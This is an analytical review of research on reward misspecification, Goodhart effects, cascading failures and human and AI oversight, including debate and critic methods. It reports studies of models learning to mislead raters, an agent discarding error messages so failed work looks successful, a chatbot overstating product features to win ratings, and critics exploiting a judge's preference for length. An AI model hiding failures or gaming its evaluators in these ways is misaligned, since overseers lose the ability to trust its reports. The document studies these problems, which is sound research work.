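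Copies of a model share all their parameters, so a request that makes one copy fail tends to make the others fail too. This weakens any safeguard that uses one copy to check another. Suppose one model writes code, another reviews it, and each misses 1% of dangerous flaws. If they miss flaws independently, one in 10,000 gets past both. If the reviewer is a copy that misses exactly the same flaws, one in 100 gets past both and the review achieves nothing. Even if the two models share only a tenth of their misses, about one flaw in 900 gets past both.

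### Goals that leave something out

Repetition and shared parameters multiply a model's existing errors. Optimisation can also make errors more common, because searching for high scores favours outputs that the score overrates. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) derives conditions under which the outcome must be bad. In the paper's model, people value several goods, and a machine maximises a score that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one good means less of another. Each good also has a lowest possible level.

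If the machine settles on a final state, every good that the score leaves out will be at its minimum. Otherwise, the machine could raise the score by giving up a little of an omitted good and using the freed resources to produce more of a good that the score includes, so the state would not be final.

Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. People value *x* + *y*, limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and neither good can fall below zero. Beauty is hard to measure, so the machine maximises happiness alone. The table shows a machine that starts with three units of each good and gives up beauty only when more happiness requires it. The last row lowers the minimum for beauty from 0 to −10, a level that might represent active ugliness.

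| State | Happiness | Beauty | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Highest total on the way | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| End, if beauty cannot fall below 0 | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |
| End, if beauty can fall to −10 | 4.32 | −10 | −5.68 |

An overseer who watched only the early stage would see the score and the total rise together. In the last row, the machine gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 units of happiness, because the score doesn't count beauty.

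Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem generalises the last row. For any outcome, however bad, optimising an incomplete score will produce a result at least that bad if some omitted good has a low enough floor. This holds for every incomplete score exactly when the world meets a condition called compactness. Roughly, for any chosen level of value, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or below that level.

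Neth objects that this condition is too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the floor may be high enough to prevent a loss. A machine that starts with two units of each good raises the total from 4 to 4.25, even though the example satisfies compactness. It is too strong because it excludes any measure of value with a worst possible outcome, and optimisation can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth proposes a simpler condition, which is that some omitted good is now above its floor and every possible state with that good at its floor is worse than the present. If this holds, optimising the score will eventually leave people worse off than they are now.

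Neth's version is more convincing, but both results describe what happens when a process runs to its limit, and neither shows how quickly it gets there. Both also assume that the omitted good competes with the measured ones. Suppose the score for a coding assistant counts accepted suggestions and omits the variety of libraries in use across firms. Optimising that score would drive variety to its minimum only if variety reduced acceptance and training pushed acceptance as high as it could go. It isn't obvious that variety reduces acceptance much, and developers stop training well before the limit.

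A small error can still cause a large harm when a score includes everything people value. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista et al., 2026) considers a score that includes all these goods but may weigh them differently than people do. In its example, a restaurant manager cares about both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction. For some weightings, the plan that scores best serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely. That plan at least wastes nothing, since improving on one good would mean losing some of the other.

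Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose a remedy in which people change the score as the world changes. At each step, people choose the goods they currently care about most, relative to the resources those goods use, and let the machine improve them for a while. If the machine doesn't waste resources, true value is certain to rise for some distance from the starting point. People must update the score before the machine goes too far, so it must not change the world faster than they can react. Neth replies that this requires people to measure goods that they left out because they couldn't measure them.

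### Scores that are right on average

A reward model can also go wrong by misjudging a few outputs. If its score is never off by more than ε, the output it ranks highest is at most 2ε worse than the best one, because the score can overrate the chosen output by at most ε and underrate the best by at most ε. Small errors then cause only small losses, but developers can't measure the largest error over all possible outputs, only the average error on a sample.

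Cross and colleagues show the difference with a railway junction that has two switches and therefore four settings. A machine's score matches people's values exactly on three of the settings. The fourth makes two trains collide. People value it at 0 but the machine scores it at 1, so the machine chooses the collision. With 20 switches there are over a million settings, and one wrong score among them is enough to cause the same result. Cross and colleagues prove that if people consider no setting perfect, any test that allows an error on even one setting could pass a score that is highest for the worst setting. If people consider many settings perfect, a score can be highest for the worst setting only if it is also wrong about all of the perfect ones, so a much looser test is enough to rule this out.

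Lukas Fluri and colleagues (2024) proved related results for reward models in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the damage by regret, which is how much worse a policy does on the true goal than the best available policy. A policy is a rule for choosing outputs, such as a trained language model.

Suppose a reward model scores every answer correctly except one kind, which is worthless but gets the top score of 1. Such answers make up one in 100,000 of the training examples, so the average training error is 0.00001. The best genuine answer has a true value of 0.9. A model that maximises the score will give the worthless answer every time, so its regret (the true value lost by not giving the best answer) is 0.9.

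Fluri and colleagues show that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if the data covers every possibility. In this example, the developer would have to get the average error below 0.00001, and the requirement gets stricter as the bad answer gets rarer. For any fixed error above zero, there are realistic datasets on which a reward model can reach that error and still produce high regret. Penalising the trained model for moving away from the original one, as developers usually do, doesn't remove the problem in general.

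These worst-case results show that a bad reward model could fit the data, but not that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues admit that the harmful scores in one of their proofs are unnatural, with a thin spike at exactly the worst point, and they expect natural scores that pass a strict test to be mostly good. The results also assume that the optimiser finds the spike, which requires it to try the worthless answer.

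In practice, once a model starts giving the worthless answer to every request, the answer is no longer rare and raters will see it immediately. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds a method on this idea. The method repeatedly compares the behaviour the current score favours with that of a reference policy, and uses raters' feedback to correct the score. The paper proves a limit on the total regret during this process, under assumptions that include a true reward that is a weighted sum of known features. The method depends on raters recognising that the favoured behaviour is bad, and they would miss a preference for library A every time.

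### Rare outputs with enormous scores

The usual penalty for moving away from the original model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the trained model's probabilities differ from the original's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied when this penalty protects against a flawed reward. They write the reward as *U* = *V* + *X*, where *V* is the true value of an output and *X* is the error. Whether the penalty protects against the error depends on how quickly very large errors become rarer as their size increases.

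An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds a size *t* falls more slowly than any exponential as *t* grows, and light-tailed otherwise. Suppose the trained model behaves like the original except that one answer in 100,000 earns a reward of a million by error, which adds 10 to the average reward. If the original model gave such an answer with probability *q* and the trained model gives it with probability α, the divergence between the two models is about α ln(α/*q*).

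- With a heavy tail in which *q* falls as 1/*t*², *q* is one in a trillion and the divergence is 0.00016.
- With a light tail in which *q* falls as e^(−*t*), the divergence is about 10.

If the answer is ten times rarer and its reward ten times larger, the average reward still rises by 10. The divergence then falls to 0.00002 in the heavy-tailed case and stays near 10 in the light-tailed case. So with heavy tails, a model's average reward can be arbitrarily high with almost no penalty, while nearly all its answers stay the same. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic, by which they mean only that the average true value is no better than before training. The theorem doesn't show whether the rare answers are harmful or harmless.

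If true value has no upper limit and the errors are light-tailed and independent of it, loosening the penalty raises true value without limit. Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably violate the independence assumption. They also point out that a bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, and that even with heavy tails, training may well find another way to earn reward.

Kwa and colleagues then tested two small open reward models. On 16,000 texts written by a chat model, the larger one's rewards roughly followed a bell curve, which is light-tailed. Its rewards on random strings of text were harder to classify. They also searched for texts with extreme rewards. A model that produced the best of these texts 1% of the time would raise its average reward by only about 0.02, at a divergence of more than 13. These results are reassuring about those two models, but they measure the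 rewards, not the errors themselves. Kwa and colleagues warn that future rewards may come from sources with heavier tails, since such distributions are common in the world.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) summarises later mathematical work that compares the tail of the error with the tail of the true goal. Optimisation stays useful if the goal has the heavier tail. As the error's tail gets relatively heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and can then do harm, in some cases without limit. The proofs cover particular families of distributions. Maier and colleagues conclude that nobody can find the breaking point in advance, because nobody can write down the true goal, and that developers therefore need a firm limit on how far they optimise general-purpose AI.

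Their premise is sound, but an overseer who can't locate the breaking point beforehand might still notice passing it. Neth suggests stopping whenever things start to get worse, which requires only that the overseer can tell whether things are getting better or worse. That may be enough when the decline is gradual and visible, but it fails when the harm is sudden or shows up years later, as with the flaw in library A.

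### Forty-five minutes and seventy-eight minutes

In one failure of ordinary software, the American stockbroker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to install new code on one of the eight servers that sent customers' orders to the market. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on an old function. The eighth server still had that function, so customers' orders switched it on again. Years earlier, engineers had moved the code that stopped the function once an order was complete, so the server kept trading. It turned 212 orders into more than four million trades, about 1,500 a second.

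Several weaknesses let the mistake grow. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but nobody had designed these as alerts, and staff did not act on them. While looking for the cause, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, and those servers then started to make the same mistake.

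On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to its customers' Windows computers. According to CrowdStrike's own analysis, a rule in the file checked 21 pieces of information, but the program on the computers supplied only 20. Trying to read the missing one crashed the computers. Earlier files had accepted any value in the twenty-first place, so the program had never read it, and the tests had passed. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million computers had crashed, and the insurance company Parametrix estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, at $5.4 billion.

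Those 8.5 million were fewer than 1% of all Windows computers, but many belonged to airlines, banks and hospitals that had chosen the same product. The file reached all customers at once, so no early group of users could reveal the fault. It also loaded when a computer started, so many computers crashed on every restart and someone had to repair them by hand.

Both failures were broadly foreseeable. A second technician could have checked Knight's servers, and CrowdStrike could have sent its file to a few thousand computers first. Although the cases are strong evidence that small faults can do great damage, they give little reason to think an overseer could not have seen the danger. Knight's engineers could have known that a server able to trade 1,500 times a second should have an enforced limit without predicting which mistake would happen.

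### Why most small errors stay small

Knight and CrowdStrike are famous because they are unusual. Engineers botch installations all the time, and the typical cost is an evening spent putting things right. A simple model of cascades explains why. Suppose each failure causes *R* further failures on average. If *R* is below 1, the expected total from one initial failure is

1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1/(1 − *R*).

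If each failure causes *R* further failures on average, a single error leads to an average total of two failures when *R* is 0.5, ten when it is 0.9 and a hundred when it is 0.99. If *R* is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until nothing is left to fail. Spare parts, spending limits and people who notice odd behaviour all lower *R*, and three independent safeguards that each fail 1% of the time let through only one error in a million. But because the total rises so steeply as *R* approaches 1, a system can absorb errors for years and then become fragile after a modest change, such as a faster connection or one more shared component.

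Most errors may fade even if errors cause most of the harm. If losses are heavy-tailed, a few incidents account for most of the total, and a long record of small incidents is a poor guide to the largest ones. An overseer therefore has reason to look for ways a system could fail badly, but can't infer from this how likely such a failure is.

Saying that a small error "could be catastrophic" also doesn't tell an overseer how probable the catastrophe is, and the same could be said of nearly everything people build. Judged by expected loss alone, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion justifies spending up to $10 million to remove it, while a one-in-a-billion chance justifies $10. Expected loss is a poor guide when the loss is irreversible, since nobody gets a second try, but an overseer with limited attention still has to compare dangers. The theorems of Fluri, Cross and their colleagues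 show what is possible but not how probable it is. To estimate that, someone would have to know which errors training tends to produce, how often a model meets the conditions that trigger them, and what surrounds the model when it does.

### When to expect amplification

An overseer can check several of the conditions for amplification without knowing which error will occur. The table applies them to the coding assistant that prefers library A and to a hypothetical agent that installs updates on all of a company's servers.

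| Condition | Assistant that prefers A | Agent that installs updates |
|---|---|---|
| A single bad action can do great damage | No, each suggestion is harmless alone | Yes, one command can stop every server |
| Many users or machines share the fault | Yes, across thousands of firms | Yes, across the whole company |
| Training rewards a score that omits the harm | Yes, but the link to the harm is weak | Yes, if the score counts only finished installations |
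| Damage spreads faster than people can correct it | No while A is spreading, possibly yes once attackers know of a flaw | Yes, within seconds |
| Nothing limits the total | Yes, nobody limits A's share | Only if the company sets no limit |
| The damage is slow or impossible to undo | Slow, because each firm must replace A | Depends on whether working backups exist |

The update agent is the more urgent danger, but it is easier to make safe because one company can install updates in stages and keep backups. People have years to address the danger from the assistant, but no single firm can limit how many others depend on A.

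## How well people judge consequences in advance

A person who approves a model's output is also predicting what it will lead to. A rater who marks an answer as helpful expects it to help, and a company that lets an agent install updates expects its servers to keep running. Researchers have compared such predictions with what happened afterwards, on subjects from imaginary shopping trips to the spread of nuclear weapons. People are quite good at some of these predictions, but a model that learns from them can make people's predictions worse.

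### Rating advice before and after its outcome

Raters in RLHF usually give foresight feedback, meaning they score an answer before anyone has acted on it. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu et al., 2025) argues that this rewards a model for shaping the rater's expectations. The value of advice depends on what people do with it, so a rater who scores it immediately has to guess what will follow, and the advice influences that guess. If a shopping chatbot describes a television too favourably, the customer expects too much of it and rates the chatbot highly before the television arrives. Training then makes such descriptions more common.

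Write *U* for how much the customer eventually benefits. The two kinds of feedback estimate it differently:

foresight value = average of *U* over the states of the world that the rater finds likely after the conversation

hindsight value = average of *U* over states that a simulator produces without the conversation as an input

The conversation still affects the hindsight value by influencing what the customer buys, but it can't change what the television can do. The training method Liang and colleagues propose has four steps.

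1. A customer talks to the chatbot and decides whether to buy something.
2. A world model, which is an AI model that predicts outcomes, simulates what the customer ends up with.
3. The rater learns this outcome and only then scores the conversation.
4. Training favours the conversations that scored well.

In the main experiment, each shop had three products whose features only the chatbot could look up, and each customer had one absolute requirement. Buying nothing gave a *U* of 0, and buying a product that lacked the required feature gave −1. Otherwise, *U* was the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $1,860 when a suitable television cost $1,438 scored 0.77. After training on immediate ratings, a chatbot based on Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023, received an average rating of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1. Its customers' average *U*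 was −0.71, because it often said that products had features they lacked. With training on ratings given after a simulated outcome, the average rating was lower, at 0.41, but the average *U* was higher, at 0.18.

Another AI model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and raters during training. Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots on 200 people, with 100 people using each.

| | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
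|---|---|---|
| Average rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Average rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average *U* | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, from buyers' choice to keep or return the product | 64% | 23% |

The first row is the most worrying for an overseer. People rated the two chatbots almost equally until they saw the outcome, so a developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. The study was fairly artificial, because participants chose among questions to ask, received replies written in advance and finished in about five minutes. The AI raters may also have differed from people in ways the researchers missed. Liang and colleagues checked only ten scenarios, and in all of them the AI raters' choice agreed with the majority of 30 people.

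### What a simulated outcome can supply

A simulator doesn't have to be very accurate to remove the reward for exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the chatbot's own small model as the simulator, the average *U* fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above −0.71. The simulator's mistakes didn't depend on the chatbot's wording, so the chatbot couldn't gain by changing it.

But the outcome is still a forecast, which the simulator now makes instead of the rater. In the shops, a table of product features already contained the answer. Most effects have no such table, and the rater won't learn of any effect the simulator leaves out. A chatbot that trains for long enough against one simulator might also come to recommend whatever that simulator overrates, as can happen with a reward model. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple query to a simulator may not be enough when causes and effects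 stretch over many stages.

They also prove that hindsight feedback approaches ideal feedback as the rater sees further ahead. If the rater sees *N* steps, the remaining error in a comparison of two policies is at most

γ^(*N*+1) × *R* / (1 − γ),

where *R* is the gap between the best and worst benefit possible in one step, and γ, a number below 1, sets how much less each later step counts. With γ = 0.9 and *R* = 1, the limit is 3.1 after ten steps and 0.05 after fifty. It shrinks because the formula gives distant benefits and harms little weight. If a single step could bring a harm a thousand times larger, *R* would be about 1,000, and the limit after fifty steps would be about 46. The guarantee is therefore weakest for large, late harms.

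Even real hindsight would not help much with library A. Suppose raters waited ten years to see how each firm fared before they scored the coding assistant's suggestions. If somebody is as likely to find a serious flaw in A as in B, firms that chose A would do no worse on average than firms that chose B, and the ratings would not train the assistant to vary its choices. The harm comes from many firms having made the same choice, and a rater who judges one firm at a time can't see that.

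### Raters misled by training

Some raters misjudge answers that they could, in principle, check on the spot. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how training affects such mistakes, using two small models that are now old. In a reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a long passage was right, given a model's argument for one of them. In a programming task, ten students had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and could run it and write their own tests.

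RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but it made their mistakes more convincing. In the reading task, the share of wrong answers that raters accepted rose from 41% to 65% with one reward model and from 47% to 70% with another. In programming, it rose from 30% to 48%. With the first reward model, raters made the wrong decision on 58.5% of all reading answers, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

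Raters also became more confident in their mistakes. They more often reported full confidence in a wrong answer in the reading task, and 75% confidence in a faulty program in the programming task. Wen and colleagues call these results preliminary, partly because their payment scheme discouraged raters from saying they were unsure.

People made these errors despite putting in at least as much effort as before. The readers used their full three minutes both before and after the model's training, and the students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Those programs were harder to read, so the students relied more on tests, and the programs often passed all of them. In one case, the students easily found the mistake in the earlier model's program, which passed 58% of a full set of tests. The later model's program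 passed only 27% of that set but passed every test the students wrote.

The programming result needs some care because Wen and colleagues had too few human ratings to train a reward model for that task. In a pilot study, people wrote only two or three simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest tests in the dataset. This imitates weak human checking fairly closely, but the researchers chose how weak the checking would be. When they rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate and misled raters far less often, which suggests that the problem came from the ratings rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

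More recent products provide similar evidence, though from less controlled settings. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites a study in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them too readily. It also cites an analysis of real conversations with Anthropic's Claude, which found that users gave good ratings to conversations that left their beliefs, values or actions less in line with reality. A company that trained on such ratings would risk encouraging the same behaviour, but neither finding shows that RLHF caused it.

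### Raters who see only part of what happened

A careful rater can also misjudge a model's behavior because the model controls what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues analyzed this problem theoretically in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). Their example is an agent that carries out tasks by running commands on a user's computer. The agent can add a command that discards error messages, so a failed task looks the same as a successful one. It can also request a detailed log, which shows that a task succeeded but is tedious to read.

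Here is an example, with invented numbers, of how training could respond. Suppose the agent succeeds at 60% of its tasks, and a success is worth 1 to the rater, or 0.9 if the rater reads a detailed log of it. A rater who sees no error message assigns probability *p* to the agent having hidden one, so gives a score of 1 − *p*.

| What the agent does | True value | Average score if *p* = 5% | Average score if *p* = 50% |
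|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves error messages visible | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Discards error messages | 0.60 at best | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| Prints a detailed log | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

With a trusting rater, training favours an agent that hides its failures, and the rater overestimates its work by 0.35. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. With a suspicious rater, training favours the detailed log, although the plain version would have served the rater better. They call this overjustification, because the agent wastes effort on showing that its work is good. In this example, the agent's best choice changes when *p* passes 46%. Access to the error messages would help either rater, but thinking harder about a blank screen wouldn't.

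Liang and colleagues distinguish this problem, where the rater at the computer doesn't know what has already happened, from their own, where the customer in the shop doesn't know what will happen. An overseer can often fix the first problem by recording more, but then has to find time in the working day to review the extra records.

### People who supervise agents

Supervising an agent means following a long series of actions as they happen. If an agent takes 300 steps an hour and a person needs half a minute to understand each one, reviewing an hour of the agent's work takes two and a half hours. When people can't keep up, Mitchell and colleagues write, users who have to approve one request after another develop approval fatigue and stop reading closely. Experienced developers treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable account of what it will do and assume that code is correct if it passes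 its tests. As the students in the programming task found, the assumption about tests is risky once training has rewarded passing simple ones.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, adds to the problem. It is hard to notice from results alone, because if one step in a thousand is harmful, a person who approves everything without looking is right 99.9% of the time. People also tend to agree with a suggestion they see before forming their own view.

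Supervisors also gradually lose track of context. People who only watch a machine tend to lose what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, a grasp of what is going on around a system and what it means, and then have to recover it when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that the more an automatic system can do, the less practice its operators get, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. Mitchell and colleagues report early signs of the same effect among programmers, who feel distant from code that an agent wrote and struggle to fix even simple faults in it. They also warn that if developers train new models on these supervisors' approvals, careless approvals will become part of the training signal.

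Their paper is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from people's accounts of their own work. It gives good reason to expect that supervision gets worse with time and volume, but it doesn't estimate how much worse. Its suggested remedies, such as rotating supervisors and having them practise the task, are sensible but need testing on agents. Until then, a supervisor's presence is little evidence of how much they would catch. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, likewise call it an error to treat the existence of a takeover button as proof of effective control.

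### Forecasts over five, ten and twenty-five years

The effects that matter most may appear years after an approval, and researchers can rarely score forecasts that far ahead. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found that old long-range forecasts were often too vague to judge, and that in other cases nobody had reliable data on what happened. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, avoided the first problem by asking experts for numerical probabilities. In his 2005 study of political forecasts up to about five years ahead, experts struggled to beat specialists from other fields or simple extrapolation, and forecasts were less accurate the further ahead they looked. The study did not show that experts do no better than chance, though people often cite it as proof of that.

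In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) evaluated some forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that reached as far as 2022. Participants had estimated the probability that particular countries would declare themselves nuclear powers, or that particular borders would change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The researchers scored each forecast by its squared error, (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the stated probability and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always saying 50% would score 0.25.

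| | Specialists | Other forecasters | Always giving the overall frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| New nuclear powers | 0.034 | 0.057 | about 0.08 |
| Changed borders | 0.097 | 0.092 | about 0.13 |

Specialists on nuclear weapons did clearly better than other forecasters. Specialists on borders had no such advantage, although both groups were more accurate than a forecast based on the overall frequency, which nobody could have known in advance. Errors grew as people forecast further ahead, with each extra year adding about 0.005 to the squared error for borders and about 0.002 for nuclear weapons. So how far ahead people can usefully forecast depends a good deal on the subject, and being an expert on a subject doesn't guarantee better forecasts.

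These results rest on small numbers. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out before 2022, the nuclear specialists' advantage would have disappeared. They had also picked questions about borders and nuclear arsenals, which change slowly enough to give forecasters a fair chance.

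How many firms will depend on library A might be a similar question, at least for a few years, but when somebody will find a flaw in it is not. Tetlock and colleagues also mention that people commonly underestimate how quickly risk adds up, which matters for the library. If there is a 1% chance each year that somebody finds a serious flaw, the chance over 25 years is 22%.

Experts seem to have underestimated how fast AI is improving. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports on a panel that includes AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasts. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the problems in the hard section of a programming benchmark in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, new results led the institute to conclude that the median expert was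 probably underestimating progress by a wide margin. This is only one benchmark, and it measures what models can do rather than what they cause. But an overseer who underestimates next year's model will probably also prepare for smaller effects.

### Missing facts, missing time and missing skill

When an overseer makes a wrong judgement, they may have lacked information, time or ability. More effort helps much more with some of these problems than with others.

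If the rater lacks the necessary information, trying harder won't help, as with the blank screen. If the information exists somewhere, the developer may be able to help by keeping the error messages, showing the rater a product's real features, or publishing counts of which libraries its assistant picks. But nobody can supply a fact that doesn't exist yet, such as when an intruder will find a flaw.

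Lack of time is the easiest problem to fix when judging a single output. In the reading task, the correct answers came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so people could find them. Those groups hadn't read a model's persuasive arguments for the wrong answer, though, so time alone might have helped the timed raters less. Even at a minute each, judging three billion outputs would take the 25,000 working years calculated earlier, and agents add to that work. An overseer with limited hours can check a random sample thoroughly instead of glancing at everything, but will then miss most rare failures.

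Missing ability is harder to recognise, because the rater has the facts and the time and still gets it wrong. Sometimes a different person has the ability, such as a security specialist who recognises a widely shared library as a weak point. Nuclear specialists were likewise better than other forecasters at telling which countries would become declared nuclear powers and which wouldn't. For forecasts about borders, no group in the study had an advantage, so hiring a specialist wouldn't have helped. People can be trained if they find out how their judgements turned out, and Tetlock and colleagues consider this feedback critical for turning knowledge into accurate forecasts. Someone who approves a coding assistant's suggestions rarely hears what became of them, so ten years of approvals may teach them very little. AI forecasters, or AI systems that argue opposite sides of a case, might supply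 some of the missing ability.

An overseer can find out which failure is causing the errors by changing one thing at a time. The overseer could give the same raters the full record, then remove the time limit, then bring in a specialist, and see which change reduces the errors. This works only for outputs whose correct rating somebody eventually learns. It would have worked for the televisions and the programs, but for a preference like the one for library A, finding the correct rating may take years.

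## Using AI systems to help the overseer judge

An overseer who lacks the time or skill to check a model's work can get help from other models. These models can criticise the work, debate it with an opponent, break a hard question into easier ones, or forecast what will happen. Most of these methods rely on the idea that confirming a specific objection takes less skill than finding it.

### Critics, debaters and smaller questions

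A critic is a model that lists the faults in another model's output. If the critic gives an input that makes a program fail, a person may need only a minute to confirm a bug that they would have needed an hour to find.

The critic also influences what the person looks at. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a trial in which four people rated a conference paper with the help of the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the conference's own reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial this small proves little, but people who rely on one critic may well make the same mistakes, and four such reviews would then provide less evidence than four independent ones.

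In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers and training rewards the one a judge picks. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that honest arguments would win.

Debaters can also split a claim into parts and pursue only the part they disagree about. If every claim splits into ten and there are six levels, a complete check would cover a million small claims, but the judge has to settle only one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a dispute over a large code change that narrows to one function, then to one call to a library, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can look up the version without understanding the rest of the code.

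### A debate about library A

Suppose the developer of the coding assistant wants to know whether the assistant's preference for library A will make many firms fail at the same time. One model, Alice, argues that it will, and another, Bob, argues that it won't. An employee judges the debate.

Alice starts from the assistant's 60% preference for A, which the judge can confirm in the logs. Bob replies that coding agents rarely add a library to an existing project, and a sample of code changes supports this. Alice concedes this but argues that new projects alone will raise A's share. The judge can test her claim by counting the libraries in new projects.

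Bob then argues that firms run different releases of A, so a flaw in one release would affect only some firms. Alice points out that the flawed Log4j feature stayed in the software for eight years. The judge can ask an engineer how much code the releases of A share. Finally, Bob argues that firms would repair the flaw before attackers did much damage. A quick repair is unlikely unless a firm keeps a list of the components it uses, and a survey could show how many firms do.

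The debate has helped the judge see that a serious flaw in the code all releases share would expose more firms than it would without the assistant's preference. The remaining disagreement is about whether and when somebody will find such a flaw, which nobody knows. An expensive audit might show whether A contains a flaw, but not when an outsider will find it.

If the judge of a debate between two models can't tell which is right but has to name a winner, the reward will go to the more persuasive model, and training on that reward would favour persuasion over accuracy. It would be better for the judge to end the debate, estimate the probability of harm, and decide whether the developer can accept that risk.

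### People as judges

Two recent studies tested whether debate helps people who may start with false beliefs. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a session with either two debaters or a single adviser, all based on GPT-4o. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, ran five experiments with 507 people in total, using copies of Claude Opus 4.5 as debaters and advisers. The topics were little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half the participants started with a false belief about theirs.

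| Share of correct judgements | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues, single adviser | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Carro and colleagues, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

A single adviser can talk many judges out of correct answers. In 140 of Rahman's sessions, the adviser argued against a judge's correct answer, and only 49% of those judgements were still correct at the end. Stronger models may make this worse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) cites research in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

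Debate helped in both experiments, but judges who are right 57.6% of the time are not much better than guessing, which would be right 50% of the time. An overseer could improve on this by acting only on confident judgements. Among Carro's judges who had seen a debate, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for the whole group. A confidence-weighted vote among several judges was right 46% of the time before the debate and 65% after it. Letting judges discuss the debate with each other did not improve accuracy further.

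The researchers could score these judgements because the questions already had answers. Carro and colleagues wrote the competing statements themselves, without having experts verify them. Neither experiment tested whether debate helps people judge what a model's behaviour will cause years later.

### Models as judges

People can't judge billions of outputs, so developers would probably use a weaker model as the judge most of the time. When Carro and colleagues tested several models as judges, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel, copies in the minority changed their answer 25% of the time, compared with 8% for those in the majority, and minority copies were no less likely to switch when they were right.

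Carro and colleagues also summarise *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which found that debate helps only if the debaters are better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. That condition is plausible when a new model debates and an older one judges, but it doesn't hold for a question that neither can answer.

Debate may be more useful during training, where a model has many chances to learn a judge's weaknesses. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell. With a critic added, played by the same model, the critic earned more reward the more often the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, and it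 stayed high for much longer with the critic. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed a little under half the gap.

The critic learned to exploit the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this but left less room for subtle objections. Kenton and colleagues think models trained through debate will probably exploit the judge unless developers add a restriction like this.

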